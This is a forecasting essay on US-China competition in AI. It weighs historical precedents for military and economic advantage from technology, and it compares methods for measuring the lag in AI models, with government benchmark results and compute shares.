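Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence fits Q3 better because Q3 is about forced changes, but Kroenig's is a closer match for the countries competing. If Kroenig is right, the United States already has an advantage over China without AI, because it has about six times as many warheads in its stockpile. An AI lead would add to that advantage only if it changed who would suffer more in a nuclear war, for instance by helping one side find the other's hidden missiles.

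### A starting estimate for Q3

The closest precedent for Q3 is the 42 years from 1949 to 1991 in which the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons. If the Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba counts as a forced concession on a core interest, there was one event in 42 years, or 2.4% a year and about 21% over ten years. A strict panel might not count it, since Moscow had held the position for only a few months and got something in return. With no events, a standard correction is to assume half an event, which gives about 11% over ten years.

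A reasonable starting estimate is an 11% to 21% chance that one side forces the other to yield. The true uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because the estimate comes from a single rivalry. The estimate also depends on what counts as yielding. Khrushchev dropped his ultimatums over West Berlin too, and counting that as a second concession would raise the estimate to 39%. It probably shouldn't count, since withdrawing a demand is different from giving up a core interest.

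The estimate covers all kinds of pressure, with or without a technological lead. None of the six leads in the table that began in 1945 or later clearly made the main rival more likely to concede. Anyone who expects a lead in AI to have a different effect needs a reason.

### Why some leads last

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz offers one explanation, adoption-capacity theory, which Brow uses as his framework. A country that wants to copy a military innovation needs money, which Horowitz measures as "financial intensity", and an organisation able to change, which he calls "organizational capital". Cheap innovations that fit existing ways of working spread quickly. Expensive ones spread only to rich countries, and even a rich country may fail to adopt those that require its army or navy to reorganise.

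The fall of France in 1940 shows the importance of organisation. British and French armoured forces were about as large and as good as Germany's, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. The National Interest attributes Germany's six-week victory mainly to its having worked out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together. Money mattered more for the Dreadnought, because Germany already had the steelworks, the shipyards and a navy that knew how to run a battle fleet.

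The country that invents a technology may not even be the first to lead in it. A German engineer demonstrated a working radar device in 1904, and German science and industry were ahead of Britain's. But Britain connected its radar stations to a command centre and fighter squadrons in time for the Battle of Britain in 1940. The head of German air force intelligence did not mention the system among the threats to German pilots.

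Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, put more weight on the hardware. They argue that weapons have become more complex since the late nineteenth century, making them much harder to copy despite globalisation and cyber espionage. As evidence, they compare Germany's response to the Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter.

German yards caught up with the new British warship design in three to five years, although Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, had also ignored intelligence about the design and obstructed research on turbines, fire control and long-range guns. Krupp's knowledge of steel and Germany's strong chemical industry helped, because civilian skills carried over easily to warships. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and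 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, which suggests that the two fleets had similar technology.

China had more advantages than Germany. Its economy and defence budget grew much faster, foreign companies invested there, and it could steal designs electronically. Gilli and Gilli judge that its stealth fighter was still inferior to the American one after twenty years of work. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while one of the 2010s has about 300,000. The F-22 runs on 1.7 million lines of software. Three screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to hide from radar.

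Engineers learn much of what they know about building such machines by experience and cannot fully write it down, so stolen blueprints don't contain this tacit knowledge. Even an organisation that has the knowledge can lose it. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States could not reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the staff had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

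The political scientist Robert Farley objected to the comparison in The Diplomat because the Dreadnought rearranged existing technology, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had both thought of an all-big-gun ship before Britain launched one. He considers precision-guided weapons a better modern equivalent of the Dreadnought, and China has mastered those more successfully. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day and used turbines and fire-control devices that were barely out of development. They added that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft.

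The reply answers only part of the objection. Two cases cannot show whether China's difficulty came from the period or from the particular weapon, and the atomic bomb counts against a simple link between complexity and delay. It was the most demanding project of the 1940s, yet the Soviet Union, devastated by war, copied it in four years with the help of spies. Stealth does seem exceptional, and Gilli and Gilli themselves note how little it has spread despite many conditions in its favour. Horowitz disputed parts of their argument in *Correspondence*, a 2019 published exchange. He had earlier written that specific technologies are not hard to copy, so the two sides disagree about whether the obstacle is making the weapon or reorganising to use it.

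### When a leader should hold back

A country that leads in military technology may do better to delay a new weapon that rivals would soon copy. Leo Blanken, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, and the economist Jason Lepore analysed this choice in *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (2012). In *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (2017), Blanken applied the idea to the United States, arguing that slower research and development could help prevent the rise of dangerous rivals.

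Suppose a leading navy has 60 battleships and its rival has 20, a ratio of three to one. The leader introduces a new type that makes all 80 obsolete, and builds four a year. After three years, when the leader has twelve new ships and the rival has none, the rival starts to build three a year. At the end of ten years the leader has 40 and the rival 21, so the ratio has fallen below two to one. The new type makes the leader very safe for a few years but leaves it with a smaller lead afterwards.

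Holding back a new weapon makes sense if the leader has most of the weapons it would make obsolete, if rivals would copy it quickly, and if none of them is about to introduce it first. Britain's navy did roughly this in the mid-nineteenth century. It was reluctant to change its ships, let France go first with steam and iron, and then used Britain's greater wealth to overtake. By 1906 the last condition no longer held, because the American or Japanese navy would have launched a similar ship within a few years if Britain had not built the Dreadnought.

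The United States developed stealth aircraft in strict secrecy through most of the 1980s, partly to keep others from learning that such aircraft were possible. Hiding a finished weapon preserves surprise for a war, but a government cannot bargain with a capability its rival doesn't know about. To win concessions, it has to reveal what it has, and the rival then learns what to copy.

### Which cases AI resembles

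Leads in AI models look most like the past leads that rivals copied quickly. Each release shows that something is possible, as Hiroshima and Königgrätz did, and DeepSeek's four-month lag behind o1 was shorter than nearly all the lags in the table. A trained model is a file, so anyone who steals it has a working copy, not just a blueprint. Hatz lists other differences from nuclear weapons that make AI harder to control: it is digital and difficult to detect, it has uses across the economy, and private organisations do much of the research. She also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that ideas would leak from AI laboratories even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where Fuchs worked. China, like Germany in 1906, also has a large civilian industry with the relevant skills.

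Advanced chips look more like stealth, because making them depends on tacit knowledge, which Gilli and Gilli concluded is hard to steal. If only one country can eventually assemble the compute needed to train the best models, its lead in chips could prolong its lead in models. Training at the largest scale may also require some tacit knowledge, but the engineers who have it can change employers, and most have never worked under a weapons programme's secrecy rules.

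Military use of AI depends mostly on Horowitz's second requirement, the ability to reorganise. Buying or copying a model costs little compared with a battle fleet, but reorganising staffs, training and command around it could take many years, as it did when armed forces took up electricity. The country with the better model could therefore fall behind in using it, as Germany did before the Battle of Britain despite its lead in the science.

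These comparisons suggest that rivals would take between months and about four years to match a lead in models alone, and possibly ten years or more to match one that depends on chips or military organisation. They give less reason to raise the starting estimate for Q3. The American leads in stealth and precision weapons lasted for decades without forcing Russia or China to give up a core interest, and a lead in models might end before the leading country had worked out how to use it. The strongest reason to raise the estimate above 21% would be evidence that AI could disable a rival's nuclear forces, or protect the leading country from them, within the few years before the rival caught up.

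## Whether inventing or adopting a technology brought economic power

Q2 is whether output per worker will grow faster in the United States or China between 2026 and 2036. The industrial revolutions are a closer precedent for this than the history of weapons, because a country can copy a rifle or a bomb without changing how the rest of its economy works. Political scientists disagree about whether power in the industrial revolutions went to the country that invented the new technology first or the country that used it most widely.

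### Leading sectors

A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry that is said to give economic primacy to the country that controls it. George Modelski and William Thompson set out the theory in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), which traces a line of dominant economies from medieval China through Venice, Portugal and the Netherlands to Britain and the United States.

According to the theory, a breakthrough creates a new industry that at first only one country's firms know how to run. They sell to the whole world with little competition and make very high profits, which pay for investment and a navy. Orders from the new industry also help its suppliers grow. Foreign firms eventually learn the methods and the profits shrink, so the country stays on top only if it also dominates the next new industry. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) quotes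 the political scientist Daniel Drezner's description of this requirement, a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", as the common view.

### Ding's alternative

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed a rival theory in his doctoral thesis and then in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, which keep improving and need changes in other technologies to give their full benefit. No country can keep all the innovations in a technology such as electricity to itself. The advantage therefore goes to the country that spreads the technology through its whole economy, even if another country invented it.

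In Ding's account, a country can do this through "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says it fills shortages of skilled people and carries information between the makers of the technology and the industries that use it. Ding concentrates on productivity because, as he told ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, economic strength is the form of power that a country can most easily convert into others.

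The two theories make different predictions, which historians can check.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The country gains soon after the invention, while it has a monopoly | The country gains decades later, once firms have reorganised around the technology |
| Breadth | A few new industries produce most of the growth | Many industries grow more productive, including old ones |
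| Institutions | Research centres and elite schools that train outstanding inventors | Schools and associations that train many average engineers |

### Britain in the First Industrial Revolution

According to the leading-sector account, Britain owed its rise to cotton. If so, growth should have accelerated soon after the spinning jenny and the water frame appeared in the 1760s, cotton should have been well ahead of other industries, and inventors such as Richard Arkwright and James Watt should have been the country's main asset. Ding instead expects growth to have accelerated later and across more industries, led by mechanics who could build and repair machinery in any trade.

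The timing favours Ding. The Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book points out that British industrial output and total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital) did not begin their steep rise until decades after those inventions. Productivity across the economy rose only when machinery spread to many industries beyond cotton, even though cotton was profitable and made up about half of British exports by the 1830s.

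*The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system as general-purpose technologies and, surprisingly, builds most of its case on iron. Steam spread slowly, and in 1830 water wheels still supplied about as much power to British industry as steam engines did. Cheap iron went into machines, tools, bridges and railways. But it also went into cotton mills, so the iron industry's growth depended partly on cotton, the leading sector that iron is supposed to replace as an explanation.

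France had more impressive scientific schools, but Britain had more skilled mechanics. Ding points to the mechanics' institutes, where workers attended lectures at night. Most of these opened after 1820, too late to explain the first decades of industrialisation, though they may have contributed to the later surge. Apprenticeships and workshops must have trained most of the earlier mechanics.

Even if Ding is right, technology may not have been the main reason for Britain's rise. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels research centre, that his book tries only to explain how technology, if it drove the rise, gave Britain its lead in productivity.

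### The United States and Germany in the Second

Between 1870 and 1914, Germany had the world's best chemists, made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and was strong in steel and electrical equipment. According to leading-sector theory, these strengths should have made Germany the most productive economy soon after the breakthroughs in those industries. Ding's theory predicts that the United States would become the most productive instead, and more gradually, because it was better at spreading new production methods across industries.

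The most important of those methods was interchangeable manufacture. Specialised machine tools cut parts so exactly that any part would fit any copy of the product, and workers no longer had to file each piece by hand. American government armouries developed the system for guns in the first half of the nineteenth century. Manufacturers then applied it to sewing machines, farm equipment, bicycles and eventually cars, and the same toolmakers often supplied all of these industries.

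American output per head passed Britain's in the first years of the twentieth century. Germany's was about 70% of the American level in 1913, by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, and still below Britain's. Germany led in dyes until the First World War, but that lead did not make the average German worker more productive than the average American.

The Foundation for American Innovation also credits electricity, chemical methods and the internal combustion engine with the American rise. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) dates the takeoff of American electrification to the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb, which is too late for electricity to explain the rise before 1914. Ding's explanation for that period therefore depends heavily on machine tools.

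Germany trained better research chemists, while American colleges trained more mechanical engineers of ordinary ability, many of them at state colleges that Congress had supported with land grants since 1862. This fits Ding's theory. But the United States also had cheap coal and iron ore, a huge domestic market, and high wages that gave employers a reason to buy machines. Germany lacked most of these, so the comparison cannot show how much of the American lead came from training.

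### Japan's challenge in the Third

In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and made about half of the world's semiconductors. Leading-sector theory predicts that Japan would overtake the United States, as many people at the time expected. Ding's theory predicts that it would do so only if Japanese offices, shops and banks also made better use of computers.

Japan stopped catching up with the United States in the early 1990s, when its output per head peaked at about 85% of the American level. Ding told the China Leadership Monitor that Japan's total factor productivity grew as fast as America's in the industries that made information technology, but that Japan fell far behind in the industries that used it intensively. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per head as Japan between 2000 and 2005. It also had far more people with computer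 science degrees.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews with Ding's reply. In it, the political scientist David Kang offers a different explanation. He thinks Japan's smaller population made it very unlikely ever to match the American economy, and that complacency kept it from reforming. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding answers that he measures efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's economy had reached 71% of America's. Population matters little for Q2, which is about output per worker.

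Kang's point about complacency is harder to dismiss, and Japan also had a property crash and a banking crisis in the 1990s. But a general malaise should have hurt the whole economy, and the makers of information technology kept up with their American rivals. Ding's theory better explains why only part of the economy fell behind. Japanese shops and banks may also have lagged because they faced less competition than exporters and so had less reason to change, whatever skills their staff had.

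### The statistical test

Three cases about great powers can't show whether skills generally help a technology spread, so Ding used a wider sample of countries in the sixth chapter of his book. He found that computer use tended to be more widespread in countries with stronger training in software engineering.

An older, independent study of computers supports the same conclusion as Ding's. Caselli and Coleman (2001), in *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion*, measured adoption by imports of computer equipment in a large sample of countries between 1970 and 1990. Adoption was higher in countries with better-educated people, more trade in manufactured goods with rich countries, high investment, secure property rights and a small farm sector.

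Both studies support the first half of Ding's theory, that skills help a technology spread. They don't test the second half, that wider use makes a country the leading economy. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because wider computer use increases demand for programmers. Caselli and Coleman's results also suggest that trade and property rights explain some of the spread that Ding attributes to training.

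### Electricity in the British and Russian armed forces

Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at DeepMind, extended the theory to military power. They argue that a general-purpose technology helps armed forces through many small applications and through higher industrial output, both after a long delay. The forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry gain most, because most of the engineers work there.

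Russia seemed well placed to benefit from electricity. In 1904, during the war with Japan, Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat. Russia had been good at electric mines since the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from Russia's mine school. The Russian military also paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms.

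But Russia had very few other groups of experts like this one. It had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers, which its factories could not replace when the First World War cut off supplies. Its electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few manual Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read Russian marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

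Britain could recruit from a much larger civilian industry. Its forces had effective wireless communications and electrical control of naval guns, and its codebreakers read German diplomatic telegrams. Ding and Dafoe also examined the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription at a tribunal in Middlesex. Among those who said their civilian work served the country better, electrical workers far outnumbered workers in chemicals, steel or submarines.

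Russia was poorer and less well organised than Britain, so its weakness in electricity might not have been the cause. Ding and Dafoe test this with submarines, a new technology with few civilian uses. If general backwardness were the whole explanation, Russia should have been just as far behind in submarines. Yet it had 18 modern ones before the war, launched the first submarine designed to lay mines, and sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea.

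The test is clever but not conclusive. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships and Russia's best class sank eight, although only a few British boats ever operated there. Submarines of the time also ran on electric motors under water, so the two technologies were not fully separate. Electrification can explain why one force communicated better than another, but not who won the war, since Germany lost despite having a stronger electrical industry than Britain.

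The study is better evidence that adoption was slow. Even the first armed forces to take up electrical innovations did not use them widely until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have had radio from 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. Skills were also a problem, as a sergeant working as an electrician in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar abilities could earn $100.

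### Objections to the theory

Ding's critics mostly accept that diffusion matters. They question how much three cases can prove and whether anyone could have used the theory in advance.

Three cases is a small sample, and not all of them can distinguish the two theories. Britain led in both inventing and adopting, so its rise fits either one. In the reviews by Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen suggest that countries with an early monopoly on a technology may also be more likely to spread it widely. They accept Japan as the best counterexample, because it dominated new industries without using computers as widely as the United States did. Ding adds the Soviet Union, whose inventions did not spread through its economy.

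Choosing the key technology is a more serious problem. Ding's thesis lists iron and steam as candidates for both leading sectors and general-purpose technologies, so an advocate of either theory could claim them. The choice is also easier to make in hindsight, and Drezner objects that the theory is "purely retrospective" unless someone can identify general-purpose technologies before their effects appear. Ding replies that patents can help. The economist Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many fields of technology use the vocabulary of a new one. Ding also offers a rough test, which is that AI is improving electric cars but not the reverse, suggesting that AI is the more general technology.

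The same problem affects the institutions. Wei and Solingen complain that Ding infers good training systems from successful results instead of defining them beforehand. Ding concedes that he gives no precise definition and that the form of training has changed from night lectures to computer science degrees, but he maintains that its function has stayed the same. A forecaster can use that answer only by choosing a measure, such as engineering graduates per head, before knowing the result.

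Drezner also objects that if diffusion takes decades, the causes of a change in power play out over far longer than any government plans for. He adds that the theory includes little about politics, though governments can block a technology or protect the industries it threatens. Ding replies that leaders can at least avoid doing harm, for instance by not turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers, and he leaves the rest to policymakers. The long delay partly helps forecasters, because many of the engineers and training systems that will matter by 2036 already exist.

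### A starting estimate for Q2

How much room each country has to catch up probably influences Q2 more than inventing or adopting AI does. China's output per worker has grown faster than America's in all four full decades since 1980. Adding half a case to each side to correct for the small sample turns four out of four into 90%. That is a little high for a forecast, because China's growth has slowed and other middle-income countries, such as Brazil and Mexico, stopped catching up with the United States. A reasonable starting estimate is an 85% chance that China's output per worker grows faster and a 15% chance of a tie or faster American growth.

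Japan's stagnation is a weaker warning for China than it may seem, because Japan had already reached 85% of American output per head when it stalled. Ding puts China's economy at about 65% of America's, but China has four times as many people, so its output per head is about a sixth of America's at market exchange rates. Adjusting for China's lower prices raises that share, but it is still far below Japan's. Kang also notes that, by a figure in Ding's book, efficiency gains produced 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, so China has not relied only on adding workers and machines.

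Even a large American advantage in adopting AI might not lift American growth above China's. American productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% after 1995, when computers finally began to raise it, though they were not the only cause. A similar boost to America alone would still leave China growing faster under the earlier illustrative baselines of 4% for China and 1.5% for the United States.

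Ding's theory matters more for the narrower question of which country gains more from AI. In two of his cases, one country led in the new industries and another in wider use, and the country with wider use did better both times. When different countries hold the two leads, the same small-sample correction gives an 83% chance that the better adopter gains more. Ding chose the cases and the technologies, however, so 70% is a safer starting estimate. He expects the United States to be the better adopter, though he reached this view before China issued its plan to put AI into every province and ministry. He also doubts that central direction works for a technology that small firms must adopt themselves.

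The gain from AI may come too late to count. Electricity took about four decades to transform American industry, and computers took roughly 25 years from the first microprocessor in 1971. If the AI wave began with the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, a delay as long as the one for computers would end at about the same time as Q2. A delay as long as the one for electricity would last until around the 2050s, which is Ding and Dafoe's estimate for the military effects.

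### What would make AI an exception

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Engineers had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI system might do much of the engineering needed to fit AI into a company. A country short of engineers could then buy the skills along with the technology. This would shorten the delay in adoption, reduce the advantage of a country with more trained people, and make access to the best models more valuable. If the owners of those models also refused to sell to the rival country, and no open-weight model was nearly as good, the early monopoly in leading-sector theory would matter again.

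Resistance within organizations has also been an obstacle to adoption, along with a lack of skills. US Navy officers resisted radio because it weakened their authority, and managers may resist AI for the same reason. The earliest evidence that AI is an exception would come from industries that use AI but don't make it, the part of the economy where Japan fell behind. If their productivity rose sharply within a few years, even in countries with few AI engineers, forecasters would have good reason to rely less on Ding's three cases.

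## Measuring the lead in AI models and chips

Q1 is whether the best US model will be at least six months ahead of the best Chinese one at the end of 2036. Analysts disagree on the answer even for 2026. David Sacks said in June that the United States led by six to nine months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, puts the gap at two to three months (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Much of the disagreement arises because people measure different things and convert the results into months in different ways.

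### Why percentages mislead

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report, found that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today. That figure comes from a ranking in which users see two answers to the same request, without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

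A percentage lead in a rating based on users' votes means little, because the rating's zero point is arbitrary. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and on the usual chess scale the leader would win about 56% of the votes between the two models. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave those odds unchanged but cut the lead to 1.6%. Many users also ask for things that both models do well, so their votes are weak evidence of which model is better at the hardest tasks.

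In October Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, found a 3% gap between US and Chinese models, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. He used LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The gap looks small because both scores are close to the maximum of 100. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

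Less than eight weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a gap of 28%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In August, Artificial Analysis had given the American leader, Claude Opus 5, 63 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime, which probably explains much of the apparent widening, since Moonshot's newer model is unlikely to be that much worse than its predecessor.

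### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on it since September 2024. Every top-ranked model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Rhodium Group uses the same index and gives a range of three to 14 months.

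Analysts can convert ECI scores into a capability lag in two ways. They can count the months since an American model first reached the Chinese model's score, or they can divide the gap in points by the leaders' yearly progress. By the second method, a 7-point gap is a six-month lag if the leaders gain 14 points a year.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scored 157.3, the highest of any Chinese model in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had scored just below that in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed it on 5 March, so the date method gives a lag of 4.4 months at release. The leading American model in July, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, which is 5.2 points higher. At 14 points a year, that gap equals 0.37 years, which is also 4.4 months.

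The two methods rarely agree so well, as the same calculation shows for three other Chinese models.

| Chinese model and release date | ECI | First US model to match it | Lag by date (months) | Best US score at the time | Lag by score gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 | 142.7 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.5 | 161.7 | 10.7 |
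| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 | 162.5 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 | 162.5 | 4.4 |

R1's lag of about one month is shorter than the four-month minimum Epoch published, possibly because Epoch used an earlier edition of the scores or counted differently. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, but the preview scored lower than R1.

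Let L be the best American score today, F the Chinese model's score, and g the yearly progress. The score-gap method gives a lag of (L − F) / g years. This equals the lag by date only if the American frontier rose at the rate g after it passed F. The score-gap lag is longer if the frontier rose faster than that and shorter if it rose more slowly. DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared one day after GPT-5.5 Pro. If it had appeared two days earlier, its lag by score gap would have been 8.0 months instead of 10.7, while its lag by date would hardly have changed. The two methods also differ in Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models in early 2026. These models trailed by four months on average by date, but their 8-point gap was equivalent to nearly seven months at the usual rate.

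The date method is less reliable for periods when the top American score barely changed. That score rose only from 150.0 to 150.3 between August and mid-November 2025, then jumped to 153.1. A Chinese model scoring 149.9 therefore matches the American leader from August, while one scoring 150.4 has a lag more than three months shorter, even though a half-point difference is within the margin of error. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the American scores held fixed, the lag by date is 7.1 months at the low end and 2.8 months at the high end.

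The methods also measure different things. The date method measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The score-gap method estimates how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level at the leader's usual rate of improvement, so the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. At the 6 points a year that Epoch measured for models without built-in reasoning, Kimi K3's lag would be more than ten months.

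Forecasters also have to pick the right Chinese model. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, Moonshot's less publicised Kimi K2.6 had already scored 151.0, so China's lag by date was about five months rather than eight and a half.

### A starting estimate for Q1

Q1 uses the date method but measures the lag up to the day the question is asked instead of the day of release. Measured this way, China's lag had grown to 5.9 months by 1 September 2026. If no Chinese developer had released a better model, the answer to Q1 would have changed from no to yes on 5 September only because time had passed.

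Applying the rule to past dates with Epoch's scores gives an American lead of six months or more at 7 of the 24 month-ends from September 2024 to August 2026, or 29%. Starting instead in November 2023, when the best Chinese model was still well short of the original GPT-4, raises the count to 17 of 34, or 50%.

A starting estimate of about 40% lies between the two. The monthly readings are far from independent, since one good release can keep the lag small for months, and the record covers less than three years while the forecast covers ten.

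### What government tests found

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models itself. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI uses a statistical model that treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. An AI model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it succeeds half the time when the two are equal.

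CAISI then rescales capability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains the difference. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a non-public set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

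CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern in July. Z.ai placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capabilities to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, and outsiders cannot check its secret tests. But it chose the tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, and the lags it estimated, about eight and six months, are close to the 8.5 and 6.9 months that Epoch's scores imply. The two sets of estimates are not fully independent, because CAISI and Epoch use some of the same public tests.

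Tests of Kimi K3 suggest that a lag of 4.4 months on the general index is compatible with a much longer one in cyber capabilities, a field that governments care about. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so the results don't measure what the public can get from them.

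### Benchmark tuning and unreleased models

Developers can raise a model's score on a test by training it on similar material, without improving it as much elsewhere. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls this standard practice at many laboratories, some of which buy data for the tests they are behind on. American developers do it too, so it distorts the measured lag only if one side does it more or has less general ability behind its scores. Interconnects suspects that GLM-5.3 is narrower than the leading American models.

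Developers also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 tests that Moonshot selected and found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But on Epoch's index, Kimi K3 is slightly behind Opus 4.8 and nearly four points behind Sol. Forecasters should give most weight to tests that developers have neither seen nor chosen.

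No public index can include a model that its developer keeps private. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is absent from Epoch's scores, captured 57% of the available goals in CAISI's version of the browser test, against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. In June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios. If American developers hold back finished models for longer than Chinese developers do, the public lag will understate the real one. But the Chinese developer Z.ai has also delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 over cybersecurity risks, so the public lag may sometimes overstate the real one.

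### Distillation as a way to catch up

In distillation, a laboratory trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't have to pay experts to write solutions or use scarce compute to find them by trial and error. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

A laboratory can copy a model through distillation only after getting access to it, and then needs time to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result. Distillation is therefore better at keeping a lag to a few months than at eliminating it. It also makes the follower's progress depend on the leader's, so faster American research may not produce a much longer lead.

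The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks. American models may refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks, leaving fewer answers to copy. But Moonshot may simply have trained its model less on these tasks.

A better test began in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and American developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow to about nine months, from three to six, if these measures work, though it notes that several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. It also cites Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. The nine-month figure is a projection, and even if it proves right, the cause will be hard to identify because Washington was restricting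 rented compute at about the same time.

### Compute shares and spending

A country's share of AI compute depends on whether analysts count by location, owner or user. Epoch, quoted by Rhodium Group, estimated that 75% of the world's AI compute was in the United States and 15% in China in April 2025, a ratio of five to one. Kahl and Mitre's newer figures, about 70% and 10%, give a ratio of seven to one, but they count the compute each country's companies control, wherever the machines are. Because the methods differ, the higher ratio doesn't show that the American lead grew.

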